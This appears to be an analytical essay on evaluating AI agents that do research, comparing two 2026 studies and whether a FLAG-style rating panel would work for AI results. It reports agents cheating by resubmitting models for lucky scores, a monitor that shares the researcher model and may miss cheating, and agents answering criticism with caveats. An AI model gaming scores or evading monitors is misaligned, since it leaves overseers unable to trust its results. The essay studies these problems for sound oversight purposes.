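The best evidence on open-ended research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The agent could search the web, but the answers weren't online. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

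Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had written the code, managed the hardware and run hundreds of experiments with no help except when the researchers had to fix a bug in the agent software. Most collaborators whom the researchers surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck at this stage.

The problems were in the agents' scientific judgement. Each tested its most ambitious idea on small or artificial data, got a poor result and settled for something weaker. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

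The agents also handled criticism badly. They could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. A few strong papers by people would have been a useful control.

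The researchers repeated one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software. The run had similar problems with weak experiments and poor budgeting, but this agent spent all its money in just over two days. However, it used a dataset that reflected changes in the real world, which the Claude agent had done only at the end. Changing both the model and the agent software made this a better replication than another run with Claude would have been.

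The study has weaknesses, starting with its coverage of only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions themselves and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway AI progress is unlikely soon. The team has released the reviews and survey responses, and one of the two original papers is now public, so outside experts can judge the agent's paper on the same question.

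Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got much better results on problems where a score measures success. They studied ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving users or agreeing with everything they say. For each failure, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training small models for about 30 minutes at a time and trying to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks.

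The study had several of the protections that lattice groups use:

- The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system kept a held-out benchmark out of their reach.
- Each agent described its method in a short paper before the test, and could not change this text after seeing the result.
- A separate program did the scoring and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.
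- The final test was an audit called Petri, in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The researchers did not use it to choose the winning methods.

The highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model in the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study covers only the clearly measurable part of alignment research. An earlier version had the more confident title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

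Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who worked in AI safety, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers 20%. The comparison with people needs more care because they had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

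The agents' attempts were also far from independent. On the failure of agreeing with users too readily, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. All five agents used the same model, read the same literature survey and shared a forum for their results. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on one failure, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%. This suggests a trade-off, though each condition was run only once. Sharing results may help agents find a good method faster, but it also makes their agreement on a method weak evidence that the method is the best one.

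The system for catching cheating also used Claude. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and a full reading by Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 had also done the research, so it may have missed cheating it would not recognise as wrong, and 2.4% is best read as a lower limit. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the scoring or overfit the held-out data.

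In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which raised the early version's Petri score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Here the agent optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Outsiders can repeat the main experiments, since the small models are openly available and the group has published its code, but they cannot repeat this one without access to the early version of Opus 4.8.

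The two studies are compatible. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence, while those that Chen and colleagues tested could try something, get a score and try again. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an earlier success that also involved improving a score, in that case for training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

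Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in this research will be harder to find when AI systems do it. Agents optimise their work for human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect, and their results share errors because the agents share weights and training data. People who combine many such results into an argument that an AI system is safe could be far too confident, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

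### A company that rates itself

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". Its post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

FLAG's members generally do not rate their own papers, whereas for the index one company chose the definition, supplied the data and owns the rater. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. This is a reason for concern about the index, but its rater judges who led a piece of research rather than whether an answer is correct, so the direction of any error is unclear.

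People outside Anthropic could check the index by rating a random 100 pieces of the same work, though they would need access to the company's internal records. They would measure a share of 26% with an error of about 4 percentage points, which would easily show whether the true figure was closer to 10%.

### FLAG's rules applied to AI

If a group of experts tried to do for AI results what FLAG does for lattice QCD, some of FLAG's rules would carry over better than others.

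The members of a FLAG working group all come from different, rival collaborations. There are far fewer leading AI companies than lattice collaborations, and most of those companies have a financial interest in the ratings. A similar panel for AI would probably need a majority from universities, government institutes and independent evaluators. Such a mix is possible, since people from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked together on the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

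FLAG can rate a calculation from the paper alone, because lattice groups publish their spacings, box sizes and pion masses. AI companies often don't publish the equivalent information, such as the number of versions they tried. Sometimes outsiders can't test the model either. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Claude Fable 5, the strongest Anthropic model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

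AI companies have promised outsiders some more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that leading companies had signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. These promises concern the safety of companies and their models. An evaluator inside a company could also check research claims, but only if the agreement covers them and lets the evaluator publish the findings.

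Theory guides FLAG's limits, but no theory establishes how many harnesses or research questions are enough for an AI result. If a panel required at least five research questions and models from at least two companies to do the research, the study by Kirgis and colleagues would get a red square on the first requirement and the study by Chen and colleagues would get one on the second. If the panel excluded red squares as FLAG does, it would have to ignore both studies, although they are more careful than most work of this kind. A panel could start by publishing the ratings without excluding anything.

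FLAG's requirement of peer review would be a poor filter for AI results. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. With AI systems, a group can also easily write many papers, submit them all and report only the acceptances. A panel would therefore need to know how many papers a group had submitted, and it would have to do some of the reviewing itself.

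A panel could seldom average AI scores, because studies use different harnesses and test items. It could still record which results share a model, benchmark or harness, much as FLAG tracks which calculations share ensembles, and so avoid counting ten studies with the same model as ten independent pieces of evidence.

**The three-year cycle.** FLAG reports about every three years on quantities that do not change, such as the mass of the strange quark. AI models change much faster. Epoch AI found in 2026 that a leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so about 22 models would take the lead between one FLAG report and the next. Ratings of individual models would quickly go out of date, and an AI panel would have to rely mainly on updates like those on FLAG's website. Ratings of test methods and benchmarks would last longer.

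Existing bodies cover parts of this work. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, summarises the overall evidence on the abilities and risks of AI but does not rate each result against fixed thresholds. Government institutes and outside evaluators such as METR test models themselves, whereas FLAG does not run its own lattice calculations. These evaluators often depend on AI companies for access, and their reports describe their own tests, not the quality of other groups' tests.

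### Whether such a panel is worth having

The best argument for a panel is that someone has to look at all the results together to see whether they are correlated. Each company may report its own tests honestly, but the results may still share an error because all the teams used the same few models for coding and grading. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this problem. Kirgis and colleagues do not propose a panel, but they argue that open-ended evaluations are most persuasive when people with different views conduct them and publish their disagreements.

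The main argument against a review panel is that it takes too much expert time. Grading takes days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions. A reviewer who spent one working day on each of the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues would need about seven years. AI reviewers would save that time but could bring back the correlated errors that the panel was meant to find.

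Chen and colleagues suggest a different division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones. Reviewing the benchmarks would then matter more than reviewing the papers. That makes sense for failures that a benchmark measures well, but it does not help with open-ended questions or with failures that nobody has yet learned to measure, a problem they list themselves.

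Ratings also tempt researchers to aim for the rating itself. FLAG warns lattice groups against this, and AI agents are likely to be worse, since 26 attempts in one study consisted of resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. If a panel published exact thresholds, every automated researcher would have a new target to optimise for.

Checking a random sample of attempts would reduce the reviewers' work and make the checks harder to game. If the true rate of cheating in the 1,601 attempts were 10% instead of 2.4%, a random sample of 50 would include at least one case of cheating about 99.5% of the time. Human reviewers could go through 50 attempts in a few weeks, and an agent could not know in advance which ones they would read. Reviewers would catch only the cheating they can recognise, so they would need the full logs and enough time to rerun some of the experiments.
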